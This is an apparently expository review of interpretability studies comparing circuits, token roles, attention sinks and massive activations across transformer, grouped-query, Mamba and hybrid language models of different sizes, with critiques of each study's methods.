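In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". Every model gave the right answer the higher logit on at least 98% of 1,000 random questions. These questions are worded differently from the greater-than prompts for GPT-2 small, so the circuits for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

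For each question, the researchers made a corrupted version by swapping the two numbers, which changes the right answer from "Yes" to "No". They then patched one head's output at a time from the normal run into the corrupted run and measured what share of the logit gap between the two runs it restored. The table gives the three largest shares for each model. Depth is the layer of the top head divided by the number of layers in the model.

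| Model | Top head | Depth | Highest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Heads 24.5 and 24.7 stand out in Qwen2.5 3B, and they still do when the numbers have two or eight digits. Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot these heads' outputs along the two directions in which they varied most. The outputs for "Yes" questions and "No" questions formed separate clusters. The residual stream showed this separation entering layer 25 but not entering layer 24. The researchers conclude that the heads create the signal rather than just pass it on. Adding the signal's direction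 to a head's output, or subtracting it, shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion and often flipped its answer.

The other three Qwen models showed the same pattern, with one or two such heads in each. In Llama and Gemma, the two kinds of question were already separable before the top head acted, from layer 13 in Llama (top head in layer 15) and starting around layer 18 in Gemma (top head in layer 25). Bhardia and colleagues therefore think that the top heads in these two models amplify an existing signal.

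They also report that no small set of heads stands out in Llama or Gemma. Their scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, where the top head scores 2.6 times as high as the second, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5 7B. The earlier separation is stronger evidence of a difference, but it depends on a plot of only two directions. The residual stream can contain a signal that is not among its two largest sources of variation, so the Qwen models might also carry this signal before the top heads act. A linear probe at each layer would be a better test.

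The meaning of the signal is also uncertain, because every normal prompt has the answer "Yes" and every corrupted one has the answer "No". A head that represents "the first number is greater" therefore looks the same as one that represents "the answer is yes". Questions with a less-than sign would distinguish the two.

The similarity within the Qwen family is also weaker for connections than for heads. Bhardia and colleagues used path patching and found one earlier head that feeds both of the important ones in each of Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen2.5 3B. These two connections restored 0.25 and 0.15 of the gap in Qwen3 1.7B, and 0.15 and 0.10 in Qwen2.5 3B. The strongest connection between heads restored only 0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.02 in Qwen3 4B. Bhardia and colleagues describe the branching structure as consistent across the Qwen models, but these results support it clearly only in the two smallest.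 They did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because they had no clear set of heads to start from.

In this experiment, model family predicts the pattern better than size does. Qwen2.5 7B resembles a Qwen model a quarter of its size more than it resembles Llama 3 8B, which is only slightly larger. However, the two exceptions, the Llama and Gemma models, are both larger than every Qwen model. Both are also instruction-tuned, and Bhardia and colleagues do not describe the Qwen models as instruction-tuned. The experiment included only one model each from Llama and Gemma, so it cannot show whether smaller models in those families share the early, spread-out signal.

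### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh argues that one part of the design, the way heads share keys and values, predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than the number of parameters does. Besides the queries and keys that determine where it attends, a head has values, which contain the information it copies from there. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. The output of query head i is

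softmax(Q(i) · K(g)ᵀ / √d) · V(g), with g = ⌊i / r⌋ and r = h / n

In the formula, h is the number of query heads in a layer, n is the number of shared key-value heads, and d is the length of a query vector. The softmax turns the match scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The brackets around i / r mean rounding down, and g is the index of the key-value head that query head i uses. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head, and heads 6 to 11 share the second. If n equals h, the formula describes ordinary multi-head attention.

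Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The measure is heads-to-80%, the number of heads ablated, in greedy order, before the model loses 80% of its performance. A low number means the model depends heavily on a few heads.

The tasks were IOI, copying from random sequences (the usual test for induction heads), and recall of facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh tested recall twice, once on the facts each model recalled correctly and once on the facts that all three models in its family recalled correctly.

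| Model | Query heads per key-value head | IOI | Induction | Recall, own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models have lower numbers in every column, and size has no consistent effect within either family. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 6 ablations on the induction task, while a Pythia model one-fifth its size needs 22. These results are evidence against the assumption that circuits always become more diffuse as models grow.

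Some of the Pythia figures are hard to interpret. Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so a count of 135 means Venkatesh had to remove nearly all of them. Its recall may depend mainly on MLPs, which the experiment left intact. On the random sequences, the same model did worse than chance, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no measurable induction circuit. However, Makou and colleagues found the model at least 92.9% accurate on a copying task. In Pythia-6.9B, the recall count rises from 4 to 93 when only the facts change, a larger difference than most of those between the two families. Venkatesh treats this as instability specific to multi-head attention, but it also means that a single count is weak evidence about the model.

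The models' margins on IOI were also small. Pythia-1.4B had an average logit difference of 0.41, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original IOI study. At 0.41, the right name is typically only about 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one. A loss of 0.33 logits counts as 80% damage in Pythia-1.4B, and an ablation could cause that loss without removing a task-specific part.

### What one ablation removes

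A single ablation removes more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. In Pythia, it removes one head. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh ablates a shared key-value head, which disables all six or seven query heads that use it. The five highest-scoring query heads for IOI in Qwen2.5 1.5B, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all use the same key-value head, so they are not five separate findings. The same is true of the top five in each of the other two Qwen models.

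The Qwen IOI circuits are no smaller than the Pythia ones when measured in query heads. The single ablation that breaks IOI in a Qwen model disables six or seven query heads, while the Pythia models need two to five. If each induction ablation also disabled all the query heads that share a key-value head, and each hit a different key-value head, six ablations would disable 36 query heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 42 in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. Most of the difference in recall would remain, because 50 or 93 heads is still far more than seven.

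Venkatesh would probably accept part of this, since the proposed explanation is that shared values create a bottleneck. But a bottleneck doesn't show that fewer heads produce the behaviour, because six query heads that share values can still attend to six different places. A single shared key-value head is a convenient target for someone who wants to switch off a behaviour, but understanding the behaviour may still require explaining just as many heads.

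### Removing a layer-0 head

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and recall is in layer 0, which reads the token vectors before any other layer has changed them. The last steps of either task are unlikely to happen that early. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12. Removing a layer 0 head could make the model fail by damaging something that nearly every later layer needs, rather than by removing a step specific to the task.

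In Qwen2.5 1.5B, query head 6 of layer 0 is the top head for both IOI and recall. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top heads are head 1 for IOI and head 0 for recall, which share a key-value head. The two tasks have little in common, so a component that both depend on this heavily probably has a general function.

As a control, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, which did no damage and sometimes improved performance. This shows that ablating a head is not harmful in itself, but not that the layer-0 head is specific to the task. Testing that would require measuring the loss on ordinary text after ablating the layer-0 head. If that loss also rises sharply, the head is not part of an IOI circuit in any useful sense. The induction experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it scored heads by their attention to the right token. A layer-0 head that is essential for all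 processing would not score highly.

Venkatesh describes a sudden change in factual recall in Qwen models between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with the smallest model needing eight ablations and the two larger ones needing one. However, the results table lists one ablation for all three. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0 lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 36%, compared with 97% and 93% in the larger two, so the location of the most important head seems to change. Whether the circuit also becomes more concentrated depends on which ablation count is right. Three models are too few to distinguish a sudden change with size from ordinary variation between training runs.

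Venkatesh considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation for the results, but acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training text, tokenizer and training method. The recall prompts differed too, since Pythia had to complete a sentence and Qwen2.5 had to answer a question. The shared sets contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, yet Gemma had the flattest distribution of head scores in the number-comparison experiment. This is evidence that sharing keys and values is not enough to concentrate a circuit in one or two heads.

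### Features in Pythia and Mamba

A more radical change of design is to remove attention altogether. Mamba is a state-space model, which summarizes the text so far in a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In simplified form, each layer computes

s(t) = A(t) · s(t − 1) + B(t) · x(t) and y(t) = C(t) · s(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input at token t, s(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. A(t) determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, B(t) how it writes the new token into the state, and C(t) how it reads the state. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Mamba has no attention heads, so researchers cannot look for name movers or induction heads in it directly.

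Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M in *Towards Universality*. The pair is unusually well matched because both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

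Some mismatch is inevitable even without a change of design, so they repeated the search with two easier comparisons.

| Features of Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. A new random seed lowers it by another 0.05, and replacing attention with a state-space model lowers it by only 0.02 more. For more than 60% of the features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. Results for RWKV-169M, another recurrent model, were similar though slightly lower. Individual neurons, unlike SAE features, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

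The matched features also appeared in a similar order in the two models. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, and a feature in layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba. A feature's relative depth therefore carried over between designs better than its absolute depth.

These averages probably make the models look more alike than they are. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that feature pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a word or punctuation mark, which any two models reading the same text will represent, whatever their design. Pairs with more abstract meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The search in Mamba also had twice as many candidates as the one in the second Pythia model, which makes a good match by chance more likely. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave even higher correlations with fewer candidates,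 but the researchers attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features.

### Two circuits in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba-130M. They used random sequences in which A is followed by B and later appears again, and changed B in the corrupted version. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state of layer 20 lowered it by at most 2, and most other layers had little effect.

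Tracing what layer 17 had written into its state showed that only the layer's input at the token after B made a substantial difference. Earlier in the same layer, the convolution had combined the vectors of A and B at that position. Mamba therefore stores A and B together one position later than a transformer's previous-token head would record A. When A appears again, the layer retrieves B from the state.

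Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm. The intermediate steps do match, although the parts and positions differ. The team calls its comparison qualitative, and it relies on other researchers' account of transformers rather than on the same interventions in Pythia-160M. The team also doesn't know why Mamba stores information one token late.

The delay also occurs in IOI. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used prompts with three names, two of which recur in the second sentence, because they found that two-name prompts gave misleading results. The model was about 96% accurate.

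To find where information moves between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted that movement in every layer. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and every final set included layers 15 and 39. In layer 39, the convolution shifts information about each name one token forward. When they subtracted a name's average representation at this point and added another name's, the model switched to the new name more than 95% of the time.

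Layer 39 of Mamba affects the answer by writing to the last token, much as name movers do in GPT-2 small, and at a similar relative depth. But this similarity is only descriptive. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not identify the steps that detect the repeated names, so their results don't establish whether Mamba has anything like S-inhibition heads. Their main conclusion is that the methods carry over, since patching and automatic circuit searches both gave usable results.

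Removing all of layer 0 from Mamba broke the task, just as removing layer 39 did. Yet layer 0 was missing from 82% of the final sets in the experiment on movement between tokens, because in most cases the model needed it only to process each token in place. Ablating a layer can therefore break a task even if the layer contributes nothing specific to the task's main steps. Mamba's layer 0 works differently from an attention head, so this doesn't prove that the same happens in Qwen2.5, but the Qwen2.5 result needs another control to test for it.

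### Hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones such as Mamba's, so researchers can compare the two designs inside one network. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, ablated parts of RecurrentGemma (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They report that these models depend entirely on attention to retrieve information from the prompt, and that 15% of the attention heads are enough to do it nearly perfectly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) similarly found that steering hybrids through their attention had more effect than through their recurrent parts.

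*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) provides the closest thing to a matched pair, two models with the same origin and size but different attention designs. The researchers started with Llama 3.2 1B, kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for a retrieval task, and converted the other 492 to state-space heads. In the resulting hybrid, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads. The researchers chose which heads to keep by their importance for retrieval, so the experiment does not show where retrieval would develop in a hybrid trained from scratch.

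Models without attention can learn a similar strategy. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe a mechanism in transformers in which one head summarizes each segment of the prompt, such as an answer option, in a single token, and a later head retrieves the relevant summary. They regard the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla as one case of this mechanism. They also find it in state-space models, where the patterns are smoother and less distinct.

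Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tested twelve transformers and hybrids on two-step problems. For example, if a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must first find Alice, then use her name to find the place. They copied the internal state at the last token from one story into another where Alice was somewhere else. If the model then gave Alice's place in the second story, the copied state contained her name as a key, not the finished answer. In all twelve models, the largest single step in converting the key into an answer came at a layer with attention, though models with attention in every layer spread the conversion over several layers. In Nemotron-H 8B, attention layers accounted for 95% of the conversion on one task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

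This extends the earlier finding about attention to more model families, but Kale and colleagues also found an exception. They changed what the recurrent layers after the last attention layer had stored to match a version in which Alice had been in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of "kitchen" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. It usually did not change the model's first choice, so the recurrent layers contributed to retrieval but rarely decided the answer.

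Neither design nor size predicts which hybrid models retrieve from their recurrent memory. Nemotron-H does at 8 billion parameters but not at 47 billion. Nemotron Nano 12B v2 does not, but a 9-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled from it does. In both pairs only the smaller model retrieves this way, but so does Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters. Kale and colleagues point out that their models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

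Nemotron 3 Nano is also a mixture-of-experts model. Many layers in such models have several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Much of the interpretability research on these models, including *What Gets Activated* (2026), studies specialization (which experts respond to which tokens, subjects or tasks) rather than how experts work together with attention heads on one task. Circuits are also harder to compare in these models because a corrupted prompt can send a token to a different expert. Patching then changes which parts of the model run as well as the values they compute.

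### A controlled test of attention design

To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the number of key-value heads. The models would need the same training text in the same order and the same tokenizer, depth, width and number of query heads. They could not match in every other respect, because sharing keys and values removes parameters. In a typical layer whose MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, having six query heads share each key-value head removes about 14% of the layer's parameters. Researchers could train one version with that reduction and another with a wider MLP to make up for it.

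A minimal experiment would train 20 models, using two designs, two sizes and five random seeds for each combination. Sizes of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters would keep the compute manageable and allow comparison with Pythia. Several seeds are necessary because circuits vary between models of identical design. Repeating the circuit search on each model would show how much of that variation comes from the search. An alternative that needs less compute is to convert trained multi-head models to grouped-query attention with further training. But a converted model may keep its original circuit, so finding no difference between the designs would be hard to interpret.

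The ablations also have to remove equal amounts. In either design, researchers can ablate the output of a single query head before the layer combines the heads, which leaves the shared values intact. They can then ablate heads in groups of six in both designs. If the grouped-query models need fewer ablations only when researchers ablate whole groups, the concentration comes from the shared keys and values. If they also need fewer when researchers ablate single heads, the circuit itself is smaller. Researchers should use the same prompts and facts for every model and report the loss on unrelated text after each ablation, so that they don't mistake a head that all processing depends on for a circuit specific to one task.

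## Which tokens matter in small and large models

A circuit description usually names tokens as well as heads. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, GPT-2 small stores the information that "John" is a repeated name at the second "John", and later heads read it from that token. A larger model could have the same types of head but store the information at a different token. Researchers have studied this question mostly for punctuation marks and the first token of a text, which affect models more than their meaning would suggest.

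A token can matter because it stores information or because it attracts attention, and each needs its own evidence. It stores information if the model's answer depends on what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream at that position, which researchers test by changing the values there. It attracts attention if many heads give it a large share of their attention, which researchers can measure without changing anything. Neither implies the other. For example, the first token in the transformers discussed here can attend only to itself, so it cannot store anything about the text that follows, yet in many models it receives more attention than any other token.

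### Zeroing punctuation in three models

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested where three models store information: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model on RuleTaker, a set of short logic problems with the answers true, false or unknown, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" After fine-tuning, GPT-2 and Gemma were 96% accurate on new problems, and DeepSeek was 93% accurate.

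Two tests were then run at every layer. The necessity test zeroes the layer's output only at the periods and the question mark. If accuracy collapses, the model needed the information at those tokens. The sufficiency test zeroes the output at every other token instead, and if accuracy stays high, the punctuation held everything the later layers needed.

| Model | Parameters | Punctuation sufficient in | Both necessary and sufficient in |
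|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | layers 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 layers |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | first and last layers | 1 of 24 layers |
| Gemma | 2 billion | layers 12, 15 and 17 | no layer |

The GPT-2 result arises partly because models like GPT-2 make their prediction at the last token, which is the question mark in the example. No attention follows the last layer, so at that layer the token that produces the answer is automatically both necessary and sufficient. It is more informative that the punctuation in GPT-2 already holds what the model needs by layer 7, with four layers still to go.

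If the other two models, DeepSeek and Gemma, also answered at the question mark, punctuation should be both necessary and sufficient after their last layers. It was only sufficient in DeepSeek, and it was never both in Gemma. These models may have answered at a different token, or they may have defaulted to one label that was often right. Either would make the layer counts hard to compare.

### From the sentence to the period to the question mark

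Zeroing shows that information is missing but not what it was. Chauhan and colleagues therefore also patched values between prompts with different facts. One prompt might begin "Dave is nice" and the other "Ben is purple". The researchers copied the values at the first period of the second prompt into the first prompt, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. If it says yes, the period probably carried the fact. They repeated this with the words of the first sentence, without the period, and scored each layer by how often the model's answer matched the copied text.

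In all three models, copying the words worked well in the earliest layers and much less well later, presumably because the relevant information had already moved to later tokens. In GPT-2, copying the period worked best at layer 4, where the score for the words finished falling. In DeepSeek, the period's score was just above 20% in most layers but jumped to about 60% at layer 4, where the score for the words dropped sharply. In Gemma, copying the period had almost no effect in any layer.

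Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the sentence to its period during the first four layers. In GPT-2, it then seems to pass from the periods to the question mark at around layer 7. Around that layer, either the periods alone or the question mark alone is enough for high accuracy. The evidence for the earlier step is stronger because it includes patching as well as zeroing.

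Patching shows that the first period in DeepSeek carries much of the first sentence's content at layer 4, even though punctuation was both necessary and sufficient only in the first layer in the zeroing tests. GPT-2 small and DeepSeek, which is ten times its size, therefore both seem to store information at the period temporarily, though DeepSeek does so more briefly.

In Gemma, the information also leaves the words of the first sentence, but it doesn't seem to depend on the period. It may go to another token, or to several, so that copying any one of them has little effect. Chauhan and colleagues ran the zeroing tests only on punctuation, so the last word of each sentence may do in Gemma what the period does in GPT-2.

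Patching single words inside rules affected the models more similarly than patching punctuation did. For rules of the form "If x, then z", replacing z produced the matching answer about 50% of the time in GPT-2's first layer and about 5% by layer 6. In DeepSeek, the rate started at about 30% and fell at around layer 4. In Gemma, it started at about 25% and fell at around layer 7.

For rules of the form "All x are z", the score never fell below about 40%, and in DeepSeek and Gemma it was constant across layers. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as the model revisiting the word in every layer. But after the last layer, a change to a word in the middle of the prompt cannot affect the answer, so a constant score more likely reflects how often the model gives the expected answer even without the change.

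### More information, lower accuracy

At layer 4 of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, but zeroing only the periods gave low accuracy. The model did worse in the second case even though more of its original information was intact, including the question mark and all the words.

Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods and restored a growing share of the remaining tokens: one in 15, one in five, half, and four in five. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more. This confirms that the other tokens lower accuracy when the periods are zeroed, but it doesn't show why. Heads that normally read from the periods may have to attend to other tokens instead, and what they copy from those tokens may interfere with the answer. This interference would be small when nearly all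 the tokens are zeroed.

Zeroing tokens is also a problem because a model never encounters an all-zero vector in training. GPT-2 adds learned constants when it normalizes a vector and computes keys and values, so a zeroed token still sends a fixed signal to later heads. The test also seems to measure more than stored information. The question mark alone was enough at layer 4 and from layer 7 onwards, but not at layers 5 and 6. It probably didn't hold the answer, lose it and then regain it, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote unless a later layer cancels it.

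### Other differences between the three models

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in fewer layers as the models got larger, but size was only one of several differences between them.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Longest text it can process | about 1,000 tokens | about 16,000 tokens | about 8,000 tokens |
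| Encoding of word order | absolute positions | rotary | rotary |
| Fine-tuning on RuleTaker | all weights | small added matrices | small added matrices |

Chauhan and colleagues suggest two explanations other than size. One is context length, which they say is shortest in GPT-2 and longest in Gemma, but in their table DeepSeek's context length is twice Gemma's. The other is that Gemma was trained by distillation, that is, on the outputs of a larger model.

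The fine-tuning method may matter at least as much. For DeepSeek and Gemma, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For GPT-2, they trained every weight, which allows much larger changes in where the model stores information. GPT-2 could have come to rely on punctuation during this training, which used short sentences that all end in a period. To find out, researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 with LoRA, or run the same tests on several sizes of Pythia with one fine-tuning method.

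### Sentiment stored at commas

A less disruptive experiment gives better evidence that punctuation stores information in models above a billion parameters. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text. They found it using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and several methods gave similar directions. They could then remove this direction at chosen tokens and leave the rest of each vector intact.

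Tigges and colleagues began with GPT-2 small and prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They traced the model's answer to nine attention heads. Some of these heads copy the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the last "movie", and later heads read it from there as well as from the two original words. They call this pattern the summarization motif, because a token with no sentiment of its own collects the sentiment of the text before it.

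A test of the pattern in Pythia-1.4B used real one-sentence film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction at every token eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. If a model starts at 100% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, its accuracy would fall to 62% and 82%, respectively. Since commas carry no sentiment of their own, the model must have been using information that earlier layers had stored there.

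Pythia-1.4B is about the size of the DeepSeek model, so storage at punctuation doesn't disappear once a model reaches a billion parameters. But the results don't show a trend with size, because the researchers used a different task for each model. The storage token also depends on the prompt, since in GPT-2 small it was a noun. A researcher who looks only at punctuation in a larger model could miss the same mechanism at another token.

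### Recovering earlier text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much each token reveals about everything before it. They combined a token's vectors from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The score for token i is

C(i) = −log P(w(1), …, w(i − 1) | e(i))

where e(i) is the combined vector and w(1) to w(i − 1) are the earlier tokens. A low score means the earlier text is easy to recover.

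On Wikipedia passages, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in every model tested, including several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama, while nouns had some of the highest. This finding covers more models than the work on RuleTaker or sentiment, but it shows only that a trained decoder can recover the information, not that the language model's later layers use it.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation and words from the input, including stop words, which are common function words such as "the" and "and". They tested accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark used with Chinchilla, and on BABILong, which hides the facts needed to answer a question in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

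| Model | MMLU: full text | No punctuation | No stop words | BABILong: full text | No punctuation | No stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 34.7% | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 35.9% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 36.5% | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% |

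Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MMLU and by 3 to 5 points on BABILong, with no clear relation to model size. Accuracy also fell by 2 to 6 points when GPT-4o deleted only what it judged unnecessary to the meaning. Razzhigaev and colleagues see this as support for the idea that these tokens store context. But deleting them also makes it harder to identify where sentences end and leaves text unlike most of the model's training data. Either effect could lower accuracy even in a model that stores nothing at punctuation.

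There is some evidence that punctuation also needs more processing in the early layers. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 2B to skip layers for tokens that need them less. They found that the models used more computation on the first token and punctuation in the early layers, and on words with more content in the deeper layers.

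### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head must always attend to something. When no token is relevant, many heads attend to the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. A token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little information about the text is called an attention sink.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker. The marker's value vector, which the head copies, is the shortest of any token in their example, so the sink effectively turns the head off by having it add almost nothing to the residual stream. The attention feature that Chen and colleagues transferred from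 GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium turns heads off in the same way.

To measure how common sinks are, researchers calculate each head's average attention to the first token,

S(h) = [A(1, 1) + A(2, 1) + … + A(T, 1)] / T

where A(i, 1) is the attention from token i to the first token and T is the number of tokens. The sink rate is the share of heads for which S(h) exceeds a threshold. For example, if a head reading four tokens gives the first one weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its average is 0.85, and it counts as a sink head at a threshold of 0.8.

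Barbero and colleagues used that threshold to compare three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Model | Attention heads | Sink rate | Heads at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

The share of sink heads rises with model size, but the number of other heads, which direct much of their attention elsewhere, also rises, more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest. The growing share of sink heads also affects comparisons of head types. For instance, a head's average attention to the previous token falls if the head attends to the sink more often, even if it behaves the same way whenever it is active.

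### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help deep models keep their tokens distinct. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing makes their vectors more alike. If this goes too far, the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. The researchers describe the risk by asking how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers, and show that

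effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ × the sum over all paths from i to j of the product of attention weights along the path

Here C is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Suppose a path has two steps with attention weights of 0.4 each, so it contributes 0.16. If a sink takes 80% of the attention that used to go to other tokens, the weights fall to 0.08 and the path contributes 0.0064. Models with more layers, more heads or longer texts have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues predict that they need stronger sinks. The Llama results match this prediction.

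Barbero and colleagues also tested it in Gemma 7B by replacing one word, such as "greatest" with "best". The change affected other tokens' vectors much more without the beginning marker. This evidence is less convincing than it looks, because a model that depends on the marker may stop working without it. In 120-million-parameter models that they trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the correct token typically got less than a hundredth of the probability it had with the marker.

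Sinks don't require a large model. The small models had almost no sinks when trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, but sinks were common in those trained on longer texts. At a threshold of 0.3, the sink rate ranged from 28% to 91% depending on how the researchers arranged documents in the training data and how they used the marker, with almost no difference in loss. That range is wider than the one between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, although the two are only roughly comparable because the thresholds differ.

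### Massive activations

Sink tokens often also have massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few values in a model's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. The paper counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2, and it appears in the same dimension whatever the text.

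Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing four of them in one layer of Llama 2 7B. Setting them to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model needs these values, but they hardly vary from one text to another and so carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

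This is a serious problem for experiments that zero whole tokens. The sufficiency test on RuleTaker zeroes the first token in every model, along with any massive activations it carries. A model could fail that test because it lost a constant it needs, even if the punctuation holds all the relevant information. The necessity test has a similar problem in models whose periods carry massive activations, and the tokens that carry them vary between models.

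| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, Llama 2 13B, MPT |
| First token and the first period or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, punctuation and some words such as "of" | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Llama 2 70B |

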